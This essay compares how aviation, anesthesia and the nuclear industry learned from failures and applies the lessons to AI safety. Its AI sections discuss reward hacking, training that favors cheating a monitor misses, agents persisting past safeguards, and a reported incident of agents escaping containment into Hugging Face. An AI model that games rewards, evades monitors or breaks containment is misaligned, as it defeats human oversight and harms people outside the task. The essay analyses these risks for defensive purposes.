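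Hijackers' aims were changing too. In 1969, 96 percent of them tried to reach Cuba. By 1972 only 25 percent did, after word got back about how Cuba treated them. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper demanded $200,000 and a parachute, jumped out of the aircraft, and was never seen again. By the end of 1972, seventeen others had tried the same thing. None got away with it, and the survivors who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. Manufacturers also helped by modifying the Boeing 727 and the DC-9 so that the rear door could not open in flight. Anyone who jumped from a forward door was likely to hit the plane.

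Publicity after a crash helps to spread the fix, but coverage of Cooper's escape spread his method. A 1986 study by Holden, cited by Dugan and colleagues, estimated that each successful hijacking for extortion in the United States led to two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. It found no such effect from failed hijackings.

### What screening achieved

From January 5, 1973, US airlines had to search every passenger and all carry-on luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten more in the next three years. Landes estimated from the earlier pattern that without universal screening and the higher chance of arrest that came with it, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by autumn 1976 (he gives the upper figure as 67 in his conclusion).

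Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway, using the number of hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. He calculated that halving foreign hijackings in the peak years would have been associated with 15 to 19 percent fewer in the United States. Raising the chance of arrest from its average of 45 percent to 80 percent would have prevented 55 to 63 percent of them. The risk of getting caught seems to have mattered considerably more than fashion, though fashion may have played a part.

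Landes put the net cost of screening at $194 million over the period, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting passengers' time. The net cost came to about 26 cents per passenger.

It is harder to tell which measure reduced hijackings. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and the FAA began to require police at every passenger checkpoint. Dugan and colleagues had to treat these two measures and the metal detectors as one, because all three were introduced within about a month. Using detailed records of more than 800 hijacking attempts worldwide up to 1985, they found that the three together cut the rate of new attempts on flights from US airports by about 80 percent. A hijacker's chance of success on those flights fell from 30 percent to 5 percent. A year earlier, an order for tighter screening had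 let airlines choose among several methods, and it brought no such drop.

They also separated terrorist hijackings, in which the hijackers had a political, religious or social aim, from the rest. They found that the 1973 measures cut non-terrorist attempts by about 63 percent but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. This fits the inequality, since someone devoted to a cause may care less about punishment. But the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the estimated fall in terrorist attempts was still about 47 percent and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the new measures were strictest.

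People can learn from attacks as well as from accidents, though the gains may not last. By Dugan and colleagues' count, which includes private aircraft, hijackings from US airports peaked at 39 in 1969. There were 20 in 1980, 21 in 1983, and none from 1992 through 1999.

### September 11 and the cockpit door

On September 11, 2001, hijackers seized four US airliners and used them as weapons, killing nearly 3,000 people. Many earlier defenses were based on the assumption that a hijacker wanted to land. Crews on flights diverted to Cuba had offered no physical resistance because that seemed the best way to avoid casualties, and with those hijackers it probably was. The FAA made the same assumption in its statistics, counting a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination and did not immediately die or face arrest. Dugan and colleagues point out that the September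 11 hijackings failed by that definition.

The attacks also show why a clean record means less in security than in safety. In almost ten years there had been one hijacking attempt at US airports, by a lone man whose plane never took off, and then there were four in a single morning. That would have been extremely unlikely if hijackings were independent events, like engine failures on different aircraft, but one group had planned all four. An opponent can wait until he is ready and then cause several failures at once.

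Governments responded by screening passengers and baggage more thoroughly and requiring stronger cockpit doors. Under the new international standard, a door had to withstand small-arms fire, grenade fragments and people trying to force their way in, and pilots had to be able to lock it from their seats. A US team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants considered whether such a door might create new dangers, and judged those dangers small compared with that of another attack.

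The designers of the cockpit door allowed for pilots who lost consciousness. On the Airbus A320, a member of the cabin crew can enter an emergency code on a keypad. If nobody in the cockpit responds within 15 seconds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot can also move a switch to "lock", which disables the keypad for five minutes at a time. The designers had to give someone the final say over the door, and they chose whoever was in the cockpit.

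### Germanwings Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain left the cockpit at cruising altitude. Less than half a minute later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He did not answer air traffic controllers, the cockpit buzzer, calls from the cabin or knocking on the door. Near the end, the recorder picked up violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing everyone on board.

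The door had worked as its designers intended. They had assumed that any threat would come from the cabin, and the BEA concluded that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides".

A crash in November 2013 had been a warning. A captain left alone in the cockpit on a flight by the Mozambican airline LAM set the autopilot to descend into the ground, killing 33 people. The recorder captured repeated knocking and calls from outside the cockpit. In theory, investigators and regulators could have learned the lesson from that crash.

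The reinforced door took away the Germanwings captain's chance to stop his co-pilot, but it was not the only cause of the crash. The co-pilot's intention did not come from the door, and he was not a hijacker looking for a gap in the rules. Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before such doors existed, and the captain might still have failed if he had got back into the cockpit. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, a relief co-pilot left alone put the aircraft into a dive. The captain got back in and fought for control, but the aircraft crashed and 217 people died.

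Three days after the crash, the European regulator EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this could help, because a flight attendant could open the door. But it noted that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague sitting beside them, and that the rule lets one more person into the cockpit, which could itself be a security risk.

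The BEA also considered fingerprint locks, a key that a pilot could take when leaving the cockpit, and moving the door back so that pilots could reach a lavatory without leaving the secure area. It decided that each would either weaken security or add cost with little security benefit. Because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater risk, it did not recommend changing the door.

The BEA's eleven recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' health. A doctor had diagnosed the co-pilot with a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash, but neither the co-pilot nor the people treating him told the airline or the aviation authorities. He probably feared losing his license, and he had no insurance against the loss of income. The BEA therefore wanted clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, more support from other pilots, and less severe consequences for pilots who admit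 they are unfit to fly. NASA's reporting system is based on similar reasoning.

### Faults and opponents in AI

If a misaligned AI is more like the crack, developers can find each failure, correct it and expect the total number of failures to fall. If it is more like the hijacker, some of their corrections will only move the misbehavior to places they aren't checking.

There is a good case for treating most AI failures as ordinary faults. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently do the wrong thing or because their behavior is erratic. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

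*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors have no consistent part scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models released in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, though this trend was less clear, more erratic on the hardest ones. They expect AI to cause "industrial accidents" sometimes, but think it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

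If they are right, many of aviation's methods should carry over, because erratic errors are not attempts to get around safeguards. The experiments confirmed that developers can reduce such errors by running a model several times and combining the answers. This is less useful when an agent's first attempt does something that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

The study doesn't settle the matter, though. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so a model that makes very few errors can still make some of them consistently, and those could be the dangerous ones. The measure also requires a known correct result, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, so it reveals little about what an agent does when a safeguard blocks its goal. Hägele and colleagues say their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without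 doing what its developers wanted.

Training can make an AI model adapt to a monitor even if the model doesn't understand the monitor or intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a model cheats on ten tasks out of a hundred and a monitor catches eight of the cheats. The developer penalizes those eight, which makes that kind of cheating rarer. But the other two still earn full reward, so training makes cheating of that kind more common. A developer who looks only at the monitor's results can't tell whether training has favored honest work or cheating that the monitor misses.

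An agent may also search for a way around a fix while working on a task. Developers want agents to try another approach when the first one fails, because an agent that stopped at every error would be of little use. The same persistence can defeat a safeguard. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts and an agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an agent gains nothing by repeating one failed idea 100 times, but erratic behavior makes the attempts more varied. An agent that is a "hot mess" on any single attempt can therefore still get past the safeguard, if it notices what worked.

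In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from environments that were supposed to contain them. Companies also give agents passwords and permissions so they can do useful work. Defenses against outside hackers then have the same weakness as the cockpit door, because they don't stop a threat that is already inside.

It seems safest to treat a failure as an ordinary fault only if getting around the correction would neither be rewarded in training nor benefit the agent. For example, a model that misreads a date gains nothing from misreading it in a new way. But if a model earns reward by faking a test result, any method of faking that still works after the correction will also earn reward, so developers should expect the next method to look different.

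Developers have some advantages over the FAA of 1969. They can test the same model against a proposed fix thousands of times before release, whereas Dailey could only study hijackers who had already acted. They can also try to change a model's goals, not just its chance of achieving them. And they can keep some monitors out of training, much as the FAA tried to keep its profile secret, so that the model can't adapt to them during training.

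They will need those monitors to find out whether a fix has worked. Landes could judge screening by counting hijackings, because hijackings don't go unnoticed. An AI model's misbehavior may be much less visible. If a monitor detects 80 percent fewer violations after a correction, the model may have improved, or it may have switched to violations that the monitor misses. A second monitor that played no part in the correction can help show which happened.

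## Anesthesia and the rest of medicine

Anesthetists face no opponent, and most of what goes wrong with an anesthetic is an ordinary mistake, such as a loose hose or the wrong syringe, that harms one patient at a time. Learning from failure should therefore be even easier in anesthesia than in aviation. Many doctors regard anesthesia as medicine's greatest safety success, but researchers disagree about its size and causes, and most other branches of medicine have not matched it.

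A general anesthetic makes a patient unconscious, and the anesthetist often adds a drug that paralyzes the muscles, so the patient cannot breathe unaided. The anesthetist typically puts a tube into the patient's windpipe and connects it to a machine that delivers oxygen mixed with anesthetic gases. If the oxygen stops, the patient can suffer permanent brain damage within minutes.

### Asking anesthetists about their mistakes

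Until the 1970s, researchers studying anesthesia safety mostly counted deaths. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, wanted to know how mistakes happened, including the ones that somebody caught in time. He adapted a method from the study of aviation accidents. For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), he and his colleagues interviewed 47 anesthesiologists at one hospital and collected accounts of 359 preventable incidents.

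Human error accounted for 82 percent of the incidents Cooper's group studied. Breathing hoses came apart, and people changed the flow of gas by accident or mixed up syringes. Equipment broke down in only 14 percent of the incidents, but its poor design had contributed to many of the human errors. APSF's *From the Literature* points out that in at least a third of the incidents, the anesthetist was paying proper attention and made some other kind of mental error. Telling anesthetists to be more careful would not have prevented those incidents.

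Researchers could not tell from the interviews how often such mistakes happened, because each doctor remembered an unknown fraction of them. At the first hospital, changing anesthetists during an operation seemed to help because the newcomer noticed problems, but at a second hospital such changes caused as many incidents as they uncovered. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) extended the work to 139 interviews and more than 1,000 incidents.

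### From a television program to national standards

In April 1982 the US television program *20/20* told viewers that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia that year. One of its examples was a patient left in a coma after an anesthesiologist turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide, an anesthetic gas. Cooper (2007), in *The APSF*, recalled that many patients arriving for surgery the next day asked whether the anesthetist would use an oxygen analyzer, and he thought that for most of them the anesthetist would not.

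Anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to act, because their malpractice insurance was becoming very expensive and insurers might have stopped offering it. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, lists this among the reasons anesthesia moved ahead of other specialties. A higher premium directly costs the doctors who pay it, whereas a fall in an airline's share price does not directly cost its pilots anything. Gaba adds that anesthesia attracts cautious people, since an anesthetic is dangerous and cures nothing by itself, and that the specialty's leaders were willing to admit there was a problem.

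One of those leaders was Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in 1983. He and Cooper helped organize an international meeting in Boston on preventable deaths the next year, and in 1985 they and others founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). Pierce wanted it to be independent so that it could discuss accidents without first getting approval from a large organization. As Eichhorn (2010) recounts in *The APSF at 25 Pioneering Success in Safety, But Challenges Remain*, its board brought together anesthesiologists, nurses, insurers, regulators and equipment makers, and the foundation mailed the first issue of its newsletter to 45,000 people. The foundation chose Arthur Keats to run its research grants. Keats doubted that anyone could do credible research on safety, and Cooper says they needed a skeptic "to be sure we didn't fool ourselves".

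The American Society of Anesthesiologists also started the Closed Claims Project, in which anesthesiologists study insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Because the files cover many hospitals, they include more disasters of each kind than the very few a single hospital would see.

Meanwhile a committee at Harvard's hospitals, chaired by Eichhorn, wrote standards for monitoring patients, and the national society adopted similar ones in 1986. The early standards were simple. Among other things, they required a qualified anesthetist to stay with the patient throughout and keep checking the patient's breathing and heart. Later versions added two instruments. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually of a finger, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. If the anesthetist has put the tube into the gullet instead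 of the windpipe, almost no carbon dioxide comes back, and the capnograph shows the mistake before the patient runs short of oxygen.

Equipment makers also changed their machines to make some mistakes impossible. Gaba's classic example is a system of connectors that fit only the right gas supply, so nobody can attach a nitrous oxide hose where the oxygen should go. Another device keeps the proportion of oxygen in the mixture from falling too low, which guards against the kind of mistake that *20/20* had shown. These devices work even if the anesthetist notices nothing, whereas a monitor helps only if somebody sees the reading, understands it and responds correctly.

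### Counting anesthetic deaths

The best-known figures come from *To Err Is Human*, an influential US Institute of Medicine report on medical mistakes. As quoted in *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage*, they show the death rate from anesthesia falling from two per 10,000 anesthetics to one per 200,000 to 300,000, a 40- to 60-fold drop. Eichhorn claims a 10- to 20-fold drop in deaths and severe injuries, and only for healthy patients having routine anesthetics.

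Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, checked the Institute's claim and found that its reference did not identify the studies behind the figures. He then collected 23 published death rates covering 1955 to 1992. They varied enormously, partly because researchers had counted different things.

| Deaths counted | Highest published rate | Lowest published rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths around the time of surgery | 1 in 53 | 1 in 5,417 |
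| Deaths related to anesthesia | 1 in 1,388 | 1 in 85,708 |
| Deaths caused by anesthesia alone | 1 in 6,795 | 1 in 200,200 |
| Preventable deaths from anesthesia | 1 in 1,707 | 1 in 48,748 |

Only one study had found a rate as low as the Institute's "one per 200,000". It counted a death only if a fairly healthy patient died during the operation and anesthesia was the sole cause. Lagasse suspected that the Institute had compared a broad count of deaths from the early years with this narrow count from later, which would produce a large fall even if anesthesia had not changed.

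Lagasse also had data from two hospital networks where he had supervised reviews of every death within two days of a procedure. In about 184,000 anesthetics from 1992 to 1999, 347 patients had died. The reviewers judged that a mistake by an anesthesia practitioner had contributed to 14 of those deaths, or about one in 13,000 anesthetics. The mistake was a major factor in four, or about one in 46,000. The reviewers never blamed a death on anesthesia alone, because the patient's disease or something else had always played a part.

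Fourteen deaths are too few for a precise rate, and reviewers at other hospitals might have judged the same cases differently. The low published figures are uncertain too. Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* gives Australia's rate as one in 79,509 for 1997–1999 and one in 56,000 for 2000–2002, although anesthesia there had not become more dangerous. According to *Anaesthesia Impacts Perioperative Risk and Outcomes*, a British audit found about 20 deaths per million general anesthetics from airway problems alone, twice the usual estimate for all anesthetic causes.

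Anesthesia very probably did become safer. Published death rates around the world fell over the second half of the twentieth century, and anesthesiologists' share of malpractice payments dropped sharply. Surgeons also now operate on older and sicker patients, which would hide some of the improvement. But nobody has shown a 60-fold fall, and by Lagasse's figures anesthesia is far less safe than an airline flight.

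### The pulse oximeter trial

The usual account is that deaths from anesthesia fell because Cooper's group identified the common mistakes and hospitals bought monitors that caught them. Closed malpractice claims give this account only limited support. Reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of the injuries in claims involving breathing problems, but they knew how each case had ended and had no files on patients who went without the same monitors and were unharmed.

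A randomized trial avoids both problems. In Denmark, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter during the operation and in the recovery room. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones.

The oximeter changed what staff noticed and did. They diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9 percent of the patients who had an oximeter, compared with 0.4 percent of the others. They also gave those patients more oxygen and were nearly four times as likely to send them out of the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen. Yet 10 percent of the patients with an oximeter had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4 percent of those without one. About 1 percent of each group died in the hospital. Anesthesia may have contributed to seven deaths, three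 among patients with an oximeter and four among those without.

Yet 18 percent of the anesthesiologists who took part said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80 percent felt more secure using one. The researchers included Cooper and another founder of the APSF, which had campaigned for oximeters. Johannessen, Rasmussen and colleagues (1991) titled their early summary *Pulse Oximetry does not reduce post-operative complications*.

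The trial was large enough to rule out a big drop in ordinary complications. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 9.5 to 8 percent. But it was far too small to settle whether oximeters prevent anesthetic deaths. If anesthesia killed one patient in 10,000 and oximeters saved half of them, a trial would need nearly a million patients to have the same chance of detecting the difference, about 45 times as many as the Danish one. Oximeters may also have had few disasters to prevent, because well-trained staff were already watching the Danish patients. One result did favor oximeters: 12 patients with one showed signs that their heart muscle was short of blood, compared with 26 without.

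The trial weakens the claim that oximeters were the main reason anesthesia became safer, though it does not show that they are useless. Training, drugs, equipment and standards all improved over the same years, and nobody can now separate their effects. Researchers who studied the hijacking measures of 1973 had the same difficulty. Another large trial is unlikely, because many anesthesiologists would refuse to work without an oximeter.

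The evidence for the gas connectors doesn't depend on a trial, because a hose that doesn't fit cannot deliver the wrong gas. A trial could still show how many lives this saves.

### Five barriers

*Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) puts the risk of a disastrous death at close to one in a million for a fairly healthy patient having an anesthetic, and nearer one in 10,000 for surgery. If anesthesia improved by studying its mistakes, other doctors should have been able to copy it. Amalberti and his colleagues argue that hospitals already have most of the safety tools that airlines have, but are held back by what their staff would have to give up.

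The first barrier is unlimited ambition. An airline will cancel a flight in bad weather even if its captain could probably land safely. Surgeons often attempt an operation that may well fail, because the patient will die without it. Amalberti and colleagues put the risk of death near one in 100 where experts accept no limits on what they try, as in complex heart surgery on children and Himalayan climbing. These people are usually highly skilled, which leads them to take on harder cases.

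Next, professionals have to give up some of their independence, because safety also depends on their thinking about colleagues they don't see. For example, a surgeon and the team in the room may manage an operation well even though it overruns by several hours, while the ward waiting for the patient is unprepared.

The third barrier is the craftsman's pride in being different from other craftsmen. Airline passengers don't know or care who is flying, because they assume that pilots are about equally good. Amalberti and colleagues call professionals who are interchangeable in this way "equivalent actors". Most patients see their anesthesiologist the same way, but they choose their surgeon by name and expect the result to depend on that choice.

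Activities that have crossed these three barriers face two more, which their success creates. As accidents become rare, the public tolerates them less, and each group of professionals protects itself from blame by adding rules that burden everyone else. First, then, somebody senior has to decide which rules are worth keeping. After many patients in France caught HIV from transfusions in the 1980s, the authorities added dozens of controls. Transfusions became much safer, but donors became scarce, many doctors used less blood, and severe anemia returned. Second, organizations have to remove rules as well as add them. European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new policies, rules and guidance documents a year and never withdrew the old ones, although the accident rate had stopped falling.

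This account explains a good deal, but its method can show only that a trait and danger go together, not which causes the other. Amalberti and colleagues call a trait a barrier if every activity up to some level of safety has it and every safer activity lacks it. Perhaps anesthesiologists became interchangeable because anesthesia had become safe and routine. Surgeons also treat more dangerous problems, and no change of attitude would make a heart repair as safe as anesthetizing a healthy patient. The one-in-a-million figure is doubtful too. In Lagasse's hospitals, mistakes contributed to three deaths in roughly 127,000 anesthetics given to fairly healthy patients, or about one in 42,000. Amalberti and colleagues say that their argument needs only the ranking of activities to be right, and anesthesia probably is safer than surgery.

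In his later slides, Amalberti adds that medicine keeps changing. Researchers who examined patient records in Dutch hospitals found that the share of patients harmed by their care rose from 4.1 percent in 2004 to 6.2 percent in 2008, though better record-keeping can also raise such a figure. Doctors were treating people they would once have turned away, such as surgical patients over 85. Amalberti estimates that it takes about ten years to notice a problem in medicine, solve it locally, get the solution officially approved and spread it to everyone. He puts the half-life of medical knowledge at 5.5 years, so much of what doctors knew when they designed a fix may be out of date by the time it reaches every hospital.

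### Reports and checklists in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to copy aviation's reporting of near misses. In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small (2000) looked to other industries for lessons. At the time, preventable mistakes were killing an estimated 100,000 patients a year in US hospitals.

In medicine, as in aviation, reporting depends on trust. Lagasse says that anesthesiologists will report their own mistakes if they aren't punished for them and if the reports can improve care. Florida's voters, who wanted more openness, gave the public access to hospitals' internal safety reviews. Amalberti and colleagues wrote soon afterwards that hospital staff there were already reporting fewer incidents.

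For Cooper's study, his group interviewed people at length, asked about 23 aspects of each incident, and looked for patterns that equipment makers and hospitals could act on. A nurse who fills in an incident report at the end of a shift gives much less detail, and somebody still has to find time to analyze it. Hospitals usually lack an independent record to check the report against. In 2000 the APSF was considering whether to encourage automatic recorders, like the black boxes in airliners, in all operating rooms.

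The surgical checklist also has a model in aviation. Before the first cut, for example, the team may stop to confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation. *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* (Eichhorn, 2025) reports that anesthetists began with checklists for their machines and later adopted them for emergencies and for handing a patient to a colleague. Amalberti's slides list checklists alongside "some major successes" in operating rooms and intensive care, but he does not think they have made hospitals as a whole much safer.

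A checklist, unlike a gas connector, does nothing if people skip it or tick the boxes without looking. In most cases in the British audit of airway problems, the anesthetists had made no backup plan and had not followed established protocols or used proven equipment such as capnographs. A hospital can adopt a checklist in a day, but it takes much longer for a junior nurse to feel able to stop a senior surgeon who has skipped a step.

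### AI compared with the operating room

Anesthetists had four advantages in learning from their mistakes, and AI developers have each of them only in part. First, an anesthetist's mistake harms one patient, who has usually agreed to the risk. Many AI failures, such as a bad answer to one user or a deleted file, are similarly limited. But a flaw in a model is present in every copy, as when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users. And an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems harms people who never agreed to the risk.

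The second advantage is that the human body doesn't change. Anesthetists have replaced most of their equipment since 1978, but a breathing tube in the esophagus still kills a patient for the same reason, so a lesson about it stays true. When AI developers replace a model, they change the thing they were learning about, so their lessons may no longer apply.

Anesthetists are also trained, and they stay in the room. *Social resource as a critical and overlooked factor for patient safety* describes them as working on "a short feedback loop", watching the patient continuously and responding at once. Someone who gives an AI agent a task may have no training in how it fails, and may check the result only after the agent has worked for hours. Companies can require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, but people who approve hundreds of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them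 closely. Kelly (2023), in *Human factors in anaesthesia*, warns that even skilled staff are not a reliable safeguard by themselves, because people perform worse under pressure.

Monitoring software can watch an agent continuously, but the Danish trial shows how developers might misjudge its value. Staff with oximeters diagnosed about 19 times as many cases of low oxygen as staff without them, yet their patients had just as many complications. Similarly, a developer who reports that a new monitor catches 19 times as many suspicious actions still has to show that it reduces harm.

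Finally, anesthesiologists could gather evidence and act on it as a profession. They worked for many hospitals but shared a professional society, a newsletter and insurers' files on closed claims, and the society could set standards for all of them. Engineers at AI companies change jobs and publish research, but each company holds the logs of its own agents, and outside researchers usually see only what it decides to release.

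AI crosses the third of the five barriers almost automatically, because two copies of the same model are closer to being equivalent actors than any two pilots are. It is stuck at the first, which requires accepting limits on maximum performance, because developers compete to make their models as capable as possible.

According to Gaba, the APSF held that when the evidence is incomplete, the policy that looks safest should be the default, and anyone who wants to depart from it has to produce convincing data that the alternative is equally safe. Surgeons who wanted to operate in their own offices, for example, would need either staff and equipment equivalent to a hospital's or proof that they could do without them. Under the same rule, an AI company that wanted to let agents act without human approval would have to show that this was as safe as keeping the approval step. The drawback is that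 some safeguards that look sensible achieve nothing, and nobody will find out. But if a company could drop every safeguard that had not been proven in a trial, it could drop most safeguards against rare disasters, because testing them would require impossibly large trials.

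## Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's self-policing

Anesthesiologists raised their standards through a professional society. American nuclear utilities went further after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, setting up an institute that inspects and grades every nuclear plant in the country and shows the grades to the chief executives of all the other utilities. In September 2026 leading AI developers promised to let outsiders check their work, and the utilities' experience suggests what it would take to make such a promise effective.

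### The stuck valve

Even after a reactor shuts down, its core gives off enough heat to melt unless water keeps cooling it. Early on March 28, a fault in the water supply caused one of the plant's two reactors to shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened as designed. It should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

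A light in the Three Mile Island control room showed only that the power used to open a valve had gone off, but the operators wrongly assumed that the valve had shut. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors, they also had no gauge for the water level in the core. They judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was high, so they thought the core had plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing helped the operators pick out the important ones. About half of the core melted.

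Nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. In one projection the commission used, the expected number of extra cancer deaths was 0.7, which means there was about a 50 percent chance of none. The worst effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress. The plant was badly damaged, and the commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion or more.

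The Kemeny Commission also calculated that if molten fuel had burned through the steel reactor vessel, the concrete containment building and the rock below it would probably still have held most of the radioactivity. The commissioners could not be sure, partly because they had not considered further mistakes by the operators. But the actual damage was limited at least partly because engineers had enclosed the reactor in a strong building in case everything inside it failed.

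The industry had a warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also turned off the emergency cooling, but the circumstances were different and no serious accident followed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that they had been lucky and urged the company to send every plant clear instructions, but nobody did. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

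The same failure had occurred in 1974, when United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles did not reach TWA's pilots. The Kemeny Commission found that people in the nuclear industry often raised and studied safety problems but never resolved them. It also thought that engineers and regulators had concentrated on huge equipment failures, such as a burst pipe, and neglected small faults that operators could make worse if they were confused. After years without harm to the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction.

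### Why the utilities began inspecting each other

The commission wanted stricter regulation, but it doubted that rules alone would make plants safe. The NRC's rules had become so complicated that utilities put immense effort into following them and equated compliance with safety. The commission's October 1979 report therefore recommended that the industry also set and police "its own standards of excellence" and share what each plant learned.

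The utilities had already incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when the report came out, and it was running by December. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first person to command a nuclear submarine.

The utilities moved quickly because one company's accident had endangered all of them. According to INPO, utilities canceled nearly 100 reactors that were planned or under construction, although weak demand for electricity and high interest rates also played a part. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" until the accident showed that a badly run plant anywhere threatened the rest. Rees notes that the utilities also wanted to avoid even stricter regulation by the NRC.

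### Inspections, grades and premiums

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) gives the best short description of how INPO works. The commission studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and caused a vast oil spill.

INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the plant, where they watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. The report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking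 boxes. The visiting engineers also took good ideas back to their own utilities.

INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant serious operating problems and led to a shutdown. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1, about 40 percent of the total.

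These meetings made chief executives pay attention. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that the head of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of plants, said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear units but was less sure about two of his coal-fired ones.

INPO also posted useful lessons from its inspections on a private website, without naming the plants. This addressed the failure of 1977, because warnings no longer depended on one manufacturer deciding to write to its customers.

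INPO's grades also affected insurance. The utilities insured their plants against damage through a company they owned together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff could read the grades but not copy them, and it charged less to insure better plants. A utility that left INPO would have had to show that it had equally good oversight, and in practice would probably have lost its cover, though none had ever left. Because the insurer was mutual, utilities with good plants would also have helped pay for an accident at a bad one.

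In its first years, INPO did not grade plants and sent every report to the whole industry, and some utilities ignored its findings. After a review in the mid-1980s, it began grading plants. It also made each report confidential to the utility concerned, hoping that staff would speak more freely.

The first major test of the industry's self-policing was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep on duty. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but the company did not do enough. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

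Peach Bottom suggests that federal authority mattered a good deal to INPO's success, although Claims Journal credited chief executives' involvement and private peer review instead. INPO had been complaining for more than two years when the NRC closed the plant, and INPO's criticism of the restart plan was so damaging because the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen. Peer pressure seems to have worked best on executives who knew the NRC might act if they ignored it.

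### How much safer did the plants become?

In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave the oil spill commission these figures for a typical US plant:

| Measure | Early 1980s | About 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor (electricity produced as a share of the maximum possible) | 63 percent | Above 91 percent |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Workers' collective radiation exposure | — | About one-sixth of the 1980s level |

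The fall in automatic shutdowns is probably the most useful of these for judging safety. A shutdown of this kind means something has gone wrong, and puts the plant in the kind of situation that operators mishandled at Three Mile Island.

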